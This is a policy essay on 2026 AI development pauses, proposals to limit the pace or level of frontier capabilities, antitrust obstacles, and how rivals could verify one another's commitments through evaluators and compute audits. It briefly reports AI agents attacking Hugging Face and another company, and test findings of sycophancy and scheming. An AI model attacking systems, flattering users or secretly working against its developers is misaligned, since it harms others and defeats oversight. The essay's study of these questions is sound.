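Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares, which had been listed that month, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading in a new stock is very weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that a company's share price falls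 immediately when it slows down.

None of Anthropic's published promises clearly required this delay, because in November it would have been hard to establish that Anthropic had a clear lead or that its rivals were being careful. Anthropic chose to wait, and it will judge for itself whether it has waited long enough.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, the last on 18 November, when Anthropic would otherwise have been starting or preparing its pretraining run. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) lists the releases and quotes a Google employee, Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps build better AI.

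The releases show that neither company's restraint halted the field. They don't show that Google sped up because others had stopped. A company needs months to prepare a frontier model, so Google had probably done most of the work before OpenAI's September pause.

thezvi suggested that Anthropic return the favour after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic was ahead with Opus 5.5, so it could hold back its larger models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or somebody else caught up. Anthropic did pause its general releases in the end, but only after it had launched Fable 5.2 in November. Neither company has described its own slowdown as part of an exchange.

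### Can one company slow down alone?

At least one company, OpenAI, has stopped work without a deal. Altman said in August that the field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning as rapid AI progress raises safety, alignment*. OpenAI stopped work again a month later.

A more careful claim is that a company that slows down alone will lose its position. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence for or against this, because they were short and came from companies at or near the front. In Armstrong's race model, a leader can use its lead to take precautions without losing the race. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of that lead, so Anthropic could not repeat it many times. In the model, a company three weeks ahead would not delay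 that long even once unless it cared little about losing.

OpenAI is a partial exception, since it paused while it was behind Anthropic in revenue and, in thezvi's view, in top-end capability. But its pauses followed security failures. A developer that keeps training after its agents have attacked another company risks a second, more embarrassing incident, followed by lawsuits and perhaps new laws. It is much easier for a developer to slow down to protect itself than to slow down when most of the benefit goes to other people. Anthropic's delay is the better test of whether a developer will slow down for others' benefit, because no incident forced it.

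It's also unclear how much time the companies lost. Suppose a pretraining run takes 12 weeks, and during a six-week delay researchers find improvements that shorten it by a quarter. The run then takes nine weeks, so the model is finished three weeks late instead of six. The company can also use the chips set aside for the run for other work during the delay. But if research inside Anthropic was moving at nearly double speed, as METR estimated, stopping it for six weeks would lose about as much progress as the company used to make in 12.

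It is also unclear whether one company's restraint makes the world safer. Karnofsky's argument that some rivals would treat a pause as an opportunity was about a long pause, which nobody has tried. On 30 November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It cited the cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

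### Amodei's speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued on 12 September that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Amodei also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

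He did not support a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He writes that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can go wrong in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

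His plan had three parts: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress for companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wanted companies to set standards voluntarily while legislators worked on a law. The essay did not give a numerical limit on the rate of progress.

The 30 November sequel is more specific and relies more on the state. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* explains that public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that obeyed it could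 still be sued for harm caused by their negligence.

The limit on self-improvement would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety research.

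Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build a successor with its old model's help, and its new model would do the same work twice as fast. Without a waiting period, the successor takes 60 days. If the developer must wait 60 days before using the new model, the old model does half the work during the wait and the new one finishes the rest in 30 days, for a total of 90.

| Days needed to build the successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
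|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New model doubles the speed of the work** | 60 | 67 | 90 | 105 |
| **New model makes the work ten times as fast** | 12 | 25 | 66 | 93 |

A 90-day wait makes research take 75% longer when AI speeds it up only moderately, and almost eight times as long when AI speeds it up tenfold. The rule therefore has its greatest effect in the situation Amodei fears most. These figures assume that research work sets the pace. If the developer is mainly waiting for chips, the rule delays it less.

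The wait would also give testers more time. A 90-day period contains about 64 business days, so the team of five in the earlier example, which needed 80 for a full assessment, could complete four-fifths of it before the company started using the model to develop its successor. Anthropic's 14 days contain 10 business days, half of what the EU's Code of Practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. But the waiting period restricts only the model's use in research, so a company could still rush its tests to meet a release date unless the law's testing rules prevented it.

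Much depends on definitions the proposal hasn't settled. Someone has to decide how much more capable a model must be before the wait applies, and a developer could avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps. The exemption for safety research is sensible, but it could let through work that increases capabilities, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it a better researcher.

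### OpenAI's thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It would limit how capable AI becomes, whereas the waiting period limits the speed of progress. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The proposal would also limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and this limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

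The idea of thresholds builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It proposes to measure capability mainly by how well a model predicts text, and has decided to publish its own figures.

Diario TI points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would verify that developers respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. The post also gives governments no particular role. Altman called the limits a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

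The two proposals would affect a developer that lacks testing capacity differently. A waiting period is the same length for everyone and ends on a known date, even if the developer has learned little by then. Under a threshold system, a developer that can't test well enough to demonstrate its safeguards has to stop, while a rival with better testers continues. That gives it a strong reason to hire testers, or to argue for a standard of proof that its existing team can meet. OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement, so a developer could make that argument each time.

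If safety research stalls, thresholds are safer than a waiting period, which would end even without progress. Amodei partly addresses this by letting an agency extend the wait or block a model. But the agency would then need someone to collect the same evidence about safeguards that OpenAI's plan requires.

### Too slow, too exclusive or too risky

People who want AI development to stop altogether can reply to Amodei that if today's models are as rich a source of insight as he says, researchers could study them without building stronger ones. The waiting period also adds less time than he wants. In the example where a new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-to-90-day wait adds 30 to 45 days to each generation, so it would take eight to 12 generations for the waits to add up to one extra year.

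The best reply is probably that some dangers appear only in more capable models, so methods that work on current models may fail on later ones. That is a reason to build more capable models at some point, but it doesn't show that a few weeks between generations is enough.

thezvi finds even the "top" in Anthropic's race to the top badly inadequate, and worries that the required tests would have no consequences. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a law adds little unless a failed test can stop them. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and the answer would show which of the two objections he is really relying on.

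Smaller companies worry instead that safety rules would shut them out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, thinks companies with large legal teams would write the rules and exclude everyone else. He also argues that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could switch it off. The fear of being shut out is a stronger objection to compulsory testing than to the waiting period. Anthropic applies the wait only to new models that advance the frontier, so it would hold back the leaders while other companies caught up. A law could still burden smaller developers if it covered a broader range of models.

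Whether waiting would let Chinese developers catch up depends partly on how long the delay is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If research ran at double speed, waiting 60 to 90 days in each of three generations would set American developers back three to four and a half months. At ten times the speed, the delay would be about five to eight months, which could use up a six-month lead if Chinese developers did not wait.

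Amodei doesn't assume that China would adopt a similar limit, an idea Freedom Bunker mocks. He wants tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft of models, and measures against distillation, so that China slows down too. thezvi agrees that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and thinks it may be larger than Amodei suggests. Part of China's progress may depend on copying from American models, in which case slower American progress would slow China as well, though it is unclear by how much.

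### When cooperation looks like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own makes no agreement, so the three pauses raise no problem under this rule. An agreement to slow down together might raise one, because courts could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation, as the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

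Enforcers have reason to suspect an agreement to delay new models, even if the companies are sincere. Suppose two developers each earn $1 billion a month from their current models, and competition from new models would force each to cut its prices by 20%. If they agree to wait three months, each keeps $600 million that it would have lost, at its customers' expense. They gain this whether or not they use the time to make anything safer. An enforcer who sees only the delay can't tell whether the agreement improves safety or just keeps prices high.

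The legal risk depends on what companies agree about. Under a 2014 policy statement, competitors can usually share technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful template for AI companies but says it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. Joint safety research and common tests are riskier than sharing threat information but less risky than that kind of coordination. The risk is lower if each company still makes its own decisions, keeps its prices and plans to itself, and doesn't use the tests to exclude rivals.

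Existing protections help only in part. A federal law on cooperative research, for example, covers some joint work. Government guidelines on collaboration among competitors used to provide explicit safe zones, but the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. aicentral reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one after the comment period closed in May.

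In September, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A waiver for safety conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down.

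Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. He responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was concerned that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

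Others were more welcoming but also saw no need for an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for a waiver either, and said his company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

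Outside experts disagree about motives more than about the law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

These answers mostly concern conversations, research and testing. None of the officials said competitors could lawfully agree to hold back their models for 90 days, the kind of agreement a coordinated slowdown needs. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat coordinated slowing as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection.

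A company that wants more certainty can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. New official guidance would also help, and the department is reportedly considering some. Neither the department's answer nor new guidance would stop a customer or a rival from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress could. Holland & Knight also warns companies about their duties to shareholders, a new consideration for Anthropic now that anyone can buy its shares.

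A waiting period required by law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree with one another. OpenAI's thresholds would be more open to antitrust challenge if developers settled them privately, since competitors would be setting limits on one another's products. Amodei's plan has the same weakness in the short run, because he wants companies to start setting standards together before Congress acts, when they would have the least legal protection.

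## How can competitors check each other's commitments?

Each AI developer will want to know that its rivals are keeping to limits on development, whether those limits come from a law or a private agreement. At present, it mostly has to rely on what they say. For example, when OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026, its competitors learned of both pauses from OpenAI.

There are five claims that a developer might need to prove, and the evidence for each would reveal something it prefers to keep secret.

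| Claim | Evidence that would convince a rival | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| **We ran the test** | Dated records that identify the exact version of the model | Release plans |
| **We ran it well** | Full transcripts, the elicitation methods, and an outsider's repeat of the test | Methods that also improve products, and any dangerous answers |
| **The protection is in place** | Repeated attempts by outsiders to break it on the live system | Ways around the protection |
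| **We withheld the model** | Records of everyone who can use it, including staff | What an unreleased model can do |
| **We stopped training** | An account of what all the company's chips were doing, including rented ones | Number of chips, training methods and research plans |

Proof that a developer ran a test is only weak evidence that the test was done well. In the Heron example, records from the first week would have shown a completed test but not the bug that made the score too low.

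Companies have a harder time proving that they withheld a model or stopped training, because they have to show that something did not happen. Anyone can see that GPT-6.1 Astra is not on sale, but only people with access to OpenAI's internal records can tell whether its staff use the model.

### Published reports

A published report is the easiest evidence to get, but the company decides what goes into it. Anthropic has limited this discretion somewhat by promising to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, usually with a brief reason. It shares the complete text with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

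These measures make lying risky, because so many employees would know about it. They offer less protection against a report that is accurate but slanted. thezvi finds the reports from Anthropic and OpenAI revealing, and often embarrassing for the companies, but doubts that any reporting rules could stop xAI or Meta from gaming them if they chose to. thezvi adds that even Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy.

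### Outside review

Anthropic chooses who reviews its Risk Reports. It consults its board first, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous abilities and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They also shouldn't be organisations that depend entirely on working with AI companies to survive.

The reviewers see almost the whole report, with cuts only for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including their opinion of the redactions in the public version. They can criticise the company but can't reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

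A full review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request one. Anthropic has exceeded this minimum by having METR review parts of its February and August reports. But the reviews take time. METR published its comments on two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks after the report. Four days after the second review, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2.

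METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage, which was a pilot. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both organizations revised their documents several times. This probably made the report better, but the public can't see what was wrong with the first draft as a result.

A company can also leave evidence out of a report without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), part of Anthropic's February report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the report only summarised. METR had no specific redactions to comment on and did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the underlying evidence.

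METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing shows why a company might refuse to publish evidence that its competitors could check. METR worked from about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. This reason seems fair, and it applies to much of the evidence that rivals would find most convincing.

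A reviewer that works with several companies could help them check each other's commitments. In early 2026, METR examined four developers jointly, first writing a private report for each. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could use in the public version, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In principle, METR could also tell all four companies that the others had met a common standard without telling them how.

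A reviewer could check competitors' commitments only if the companies trusted it to keep their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a code name.

### When rivals test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so the other could test the models' own behavior. The results, published in August, appear in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

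Anthropic found OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned overall as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially their responses to attempted misuse. Models from both companies were sometimes sycophantic, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at deciding which of several conflicting instructions to follow, and generally recognised when they were uncertain. They were worse at resisting jailbreaks. In tests for scheming, which means secretly working against people's intentions, they did especially well or especially badly depending on the test.

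Praise from a competitor is more convincing than praise from the company that built the model, though two companies that test each other may both be lenient. The exchange also gave each company tests it had not thought of. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single research team could explore all the useful ways to design test scenarios.

Tests like these can show how a released model behaves and how well its trained-in protections work, but not whether a company is using a withheld model internally or has stopped training another. They also go out of date quickly. By the time the companies published their results, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, neither of which was part of the exercise.

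Access can also cause commercial disputes. That summer, Anthropic stopped OpenAI from using Claude after finding that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude* reports that Anthropic considered this a breach of its ban on using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI said that comparing rival models was normal in the industry. Anthropic continued to allow access for safety evaluation, but a company that tests a rival's model for safety also learns something about how good the product is.

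### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer. In his September plan, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. He wanted them to check whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI too.

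The companies were more cautious in private. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion was having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

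Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter. The six employees' METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects, can't see what the embedded team is doing.

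On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training.

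| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with three categories excluded | Models, data and records needed for an agreed task |
| **Contact with staff** | Employees can talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Apollo can talk freely only to approved employees, but can ask for others |
| **Length** | Amodei promised continuing access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
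| **Veto** | None | None over Apollo's conclusions |
| **Redaction** | Only in narrow categories set in advance. METR can publicly dispute a redaction. | Confidential information, including evidence for a finding, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how this affects its conclusions. |
| **Publication** | METR can publish on risks, incidents and company practices | Apollo will publish two reports. Transluce can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. |

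The main source for the terms of the OpenAI agreements is *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi, who welcomed the work but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise. None of the four organisations has the main job Amodei described, checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work.

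Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This gives some protection against a cover-up, but readers still would not know what the employee said.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks conversations with employees matter because they help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly walking back Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

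OpenAI's terms have still improved since the summer, as Apollo can now discuss redactions openly. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier three-week pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. The two organisations gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

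### Did the training stop?

A frontier training run uses a huge number of chips for weeks or months, so it is hard to hide from anyone who can see what all of a company's chips are doing.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they can perform about 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. If inspectors can account for 95% of the chips, the other 5,000 would need about 20 months to do the same. Inspectors can therefore rule out a very large secret run even with imperfect records. They could still miss a smaller one, and they would have to be sure the developer wasn't renting more chips elsewhere.

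It's harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks much like serving customers. Smaller training runs continued during the earlier of OpenAI's two pauses, which it announced in August, so total chip use would not have confirmed the pause. An inspector would have needed records of which model each group of chips was working on.

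A developer might also falsify those records. This would be harder if it saved a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and immediately published a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. Inspectors could later choose some intervals at random, repeat the training between one saved copy and the next, and compare the results. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has faked 50, repeating 60 gives inspectors about a 95% chance of catching at least one fake and takes about 6% of the original computing power.

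Repeating part of a training run shows that the run happened as recorded, but it can't rule out other runs. A company that claims to have stopped training would therefore also have to account for its chips. Inspectors need the model's architecture to repeat any training, so METR could not repeat Anthropic's training under the October terms unless the company made an exception.

These methods are still far from routine use. Researchers have tested them mainly on small models. Chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly, so inspectors have to accept close matches. Other researchers have found ways to forge records by exploiting this tolerance. There seems to be no public case of a rival or regulator using these methods to confirm that a frontier developer had paused. In 2025, METR advised the American government to prepare for rules that would make developers report large training runs,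 but an inspector would still have to check those reports.

An embedded evaluator could make commitments easier to check. METR will see saved copies of the model and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which might show when the run stopped and started. But METR's task is to look for misbehaviour by the model, and it can examine only that run.

### A common measure of capability

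Companies that agree to limit their models' capabilities need a way to measure capability that works at every company. Computing power used in training is fairly easy to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements in efficiency. Benchmarks measure abilities more directly, but models soon become too capable for them to measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

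A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, take the probability *p* that it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. If a model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be 0.73 and its perplexity about 2.1. On average, its uncertainty would be about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

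Pachocki published OpenAI's log-perplexity scores on the company's own computer code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| **GPT-4** | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| **A recent OpenAI model** | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
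| **Next range** | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* describes a proposal for developers to agree on a score that nobody will go past until researchers reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The proposal gives no number or date for the first limit.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but the first model's company divides it into 1,300 tokens and the second's into 1,000. If the first model's log-perplexity is 0.76, the second's is 0.99. The first then looks like a model that can make discoveries in mathematics and the second like GPT-3.5. Companies could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

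Choosing the test text is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI used private code that its rivals can't see, and a model may do better on code that resembles its training data. If companies published a common text, they could train on it, deliberately or by accident. A neutral organisation could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it, but it would need access to each model before later training changed it.

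Perplexity also misses much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, scored about the same. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped very little of the progress between them. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach it.

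No comparable figures from other developers are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's disclosure still gives competitors some evidence of how quickly the company is improving. Perplexity would work better as one of several measures than as the only limit.

### Few evaluators and closed doors

METR does a large share of the outside checking. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before release, and looked for weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring. It also investigated the Hugging Face incident. If METR made a serious mistake or lost its access, few organisations could take its place.

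METR seems to have more trouble finding qualified people than raising money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners.

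Some ways of protecting secrets would worsen the shortage of evaluators. For example, the companies have discussed banning evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. If five developers each needed a separate team of six, they would need 30 people with rare skills, and nobody on those teams could compare companies first-hand. But the fear of leaks is reasonable. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

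Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models, which it also needs for its own research. A company could end that access after a critical report. Evaluators might also hesitate to offend a possible buyer. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire turned it down.

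The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of AI companies signed in September, provides for independent assessments but doesn't specify how to conduct them. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. Until a law or agreement settles these points, each developer can choose its own evaluators and negotiate its own terms.

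All of these arrangements also need the developer's consent. METR's joint exercise did not include xAI or any Chinese developer. If a company doesn't take part, outsiders can still test its public models and study any published weights more closely, but they can't see its unreleased models or training records.

### When a promise needs strong evidence

Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on what its competitors do, and these gaps could stop those commitments from taking effect. Its promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Suppose there are four, all careful. If Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, and the chances are independent, its chance of getting it about all four is 41%. At 50% each, the chance falls to 6%. If one company gives outsiders no access, the chance could be close to zero, even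 if that company is as careful as the others.

Anthropic would then have no duty under this promise to delay a model, even if its own protections were the weakest of the five. It would also have little incentive to look for better evidence, which could only add to its duties. Its promise to copy a rival's better protection has a similar problem, since Anthropic would have to know how well the protection works and roughly what it costs.

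A rival that wants Anthropic to be bound by these promises therefore has a reason to give evaluators access. Anthropic's policy says the commitments may help prevent a race to the bottom if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of safety. But the policy doesn't define strong evidence, so a rival can't know in advance how much it would have to reveal. Anthropic could reduce that uncertainty by naming evaluators whose favourable verdict on a competitor it would accept, even without seeing the confidential evidence.

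## What happens to a developer that breaks a commitment?

Evidence that a developer broke a safety commitment deters other developers only if that developer faces consequences. No court or regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework. California came closest in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI over safety promises that the state considers deceptive.

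### Promises with a penalty attached

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to the race game with many rounds. Before the race, each of two developers can offer to play safe in every round, and the agreement takes effect only if both offer. If one of them then plays unsafe, the other can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that never promised can play unsafe without punishment.

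| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer** | Yes | Plays safe if the other developer also promised, and punishes it for cheating. Plays unsafe if there is no agreement. |
| **Bystander** | Yes | Does the same, but never punishes. |
| **Cheat** | Yes | Always plays unsafe. |
| **Quiet safe developer** | No | Always plays safe. |
| **Refuser** | No | Always plays unsafe. |

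Punishing a cheat also slows the enforcer. In the model's main example, safe developers move 1 step a round, unsafe ones move 1.5, and the race is 100 steps long. Suppose punishment slows the cheat by 1 step a round, to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer by 0.3, to 0.7, the enforcer wins after about 142 rounds, while the cheat would have needed 198. If it slows the enforcer by a full step, the enforcer stops moving and the cheat wins, but after 198 rounds instead of the 67 it would have needed without punishment.

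In the earlier version of the game, both developers would have been better off playing safe once the risk of a setback passed 0.33, but they kept playing unsafe until it reached 0.78. With agreements, refusers take over below 0.33, enforcers in the lower part of the range from 0.33 to 0.78, and quiet safe developers in the rest of that range.

Agreements work because an enforcer drops its precautions when it meets a refuser, so the refuser gains no speed advantage. A developer that meets an enforcer therefore chooses between a race where both are safe and one where both are unsafe, and above 0.33 it earns more when both are safe.

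Han and colleagues think voluntary agreements avoid over-regulation, by which they mean punishing developers for risks worth taking. If safe developers can punish every unsafe one with little loss to themselves, safe development spreads even when the risk is below 0.33, where both developers would earn more by being unsafe. A regulator could avoid this only by knowing the risk in advance, which is difficult with a new technology. With voluntary agreements, the regulator doesn't need to know the risk, because developers sign only when they benefit from it. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes developers, though halving the penalty leaves more unsafe development where safety is worthwhile.

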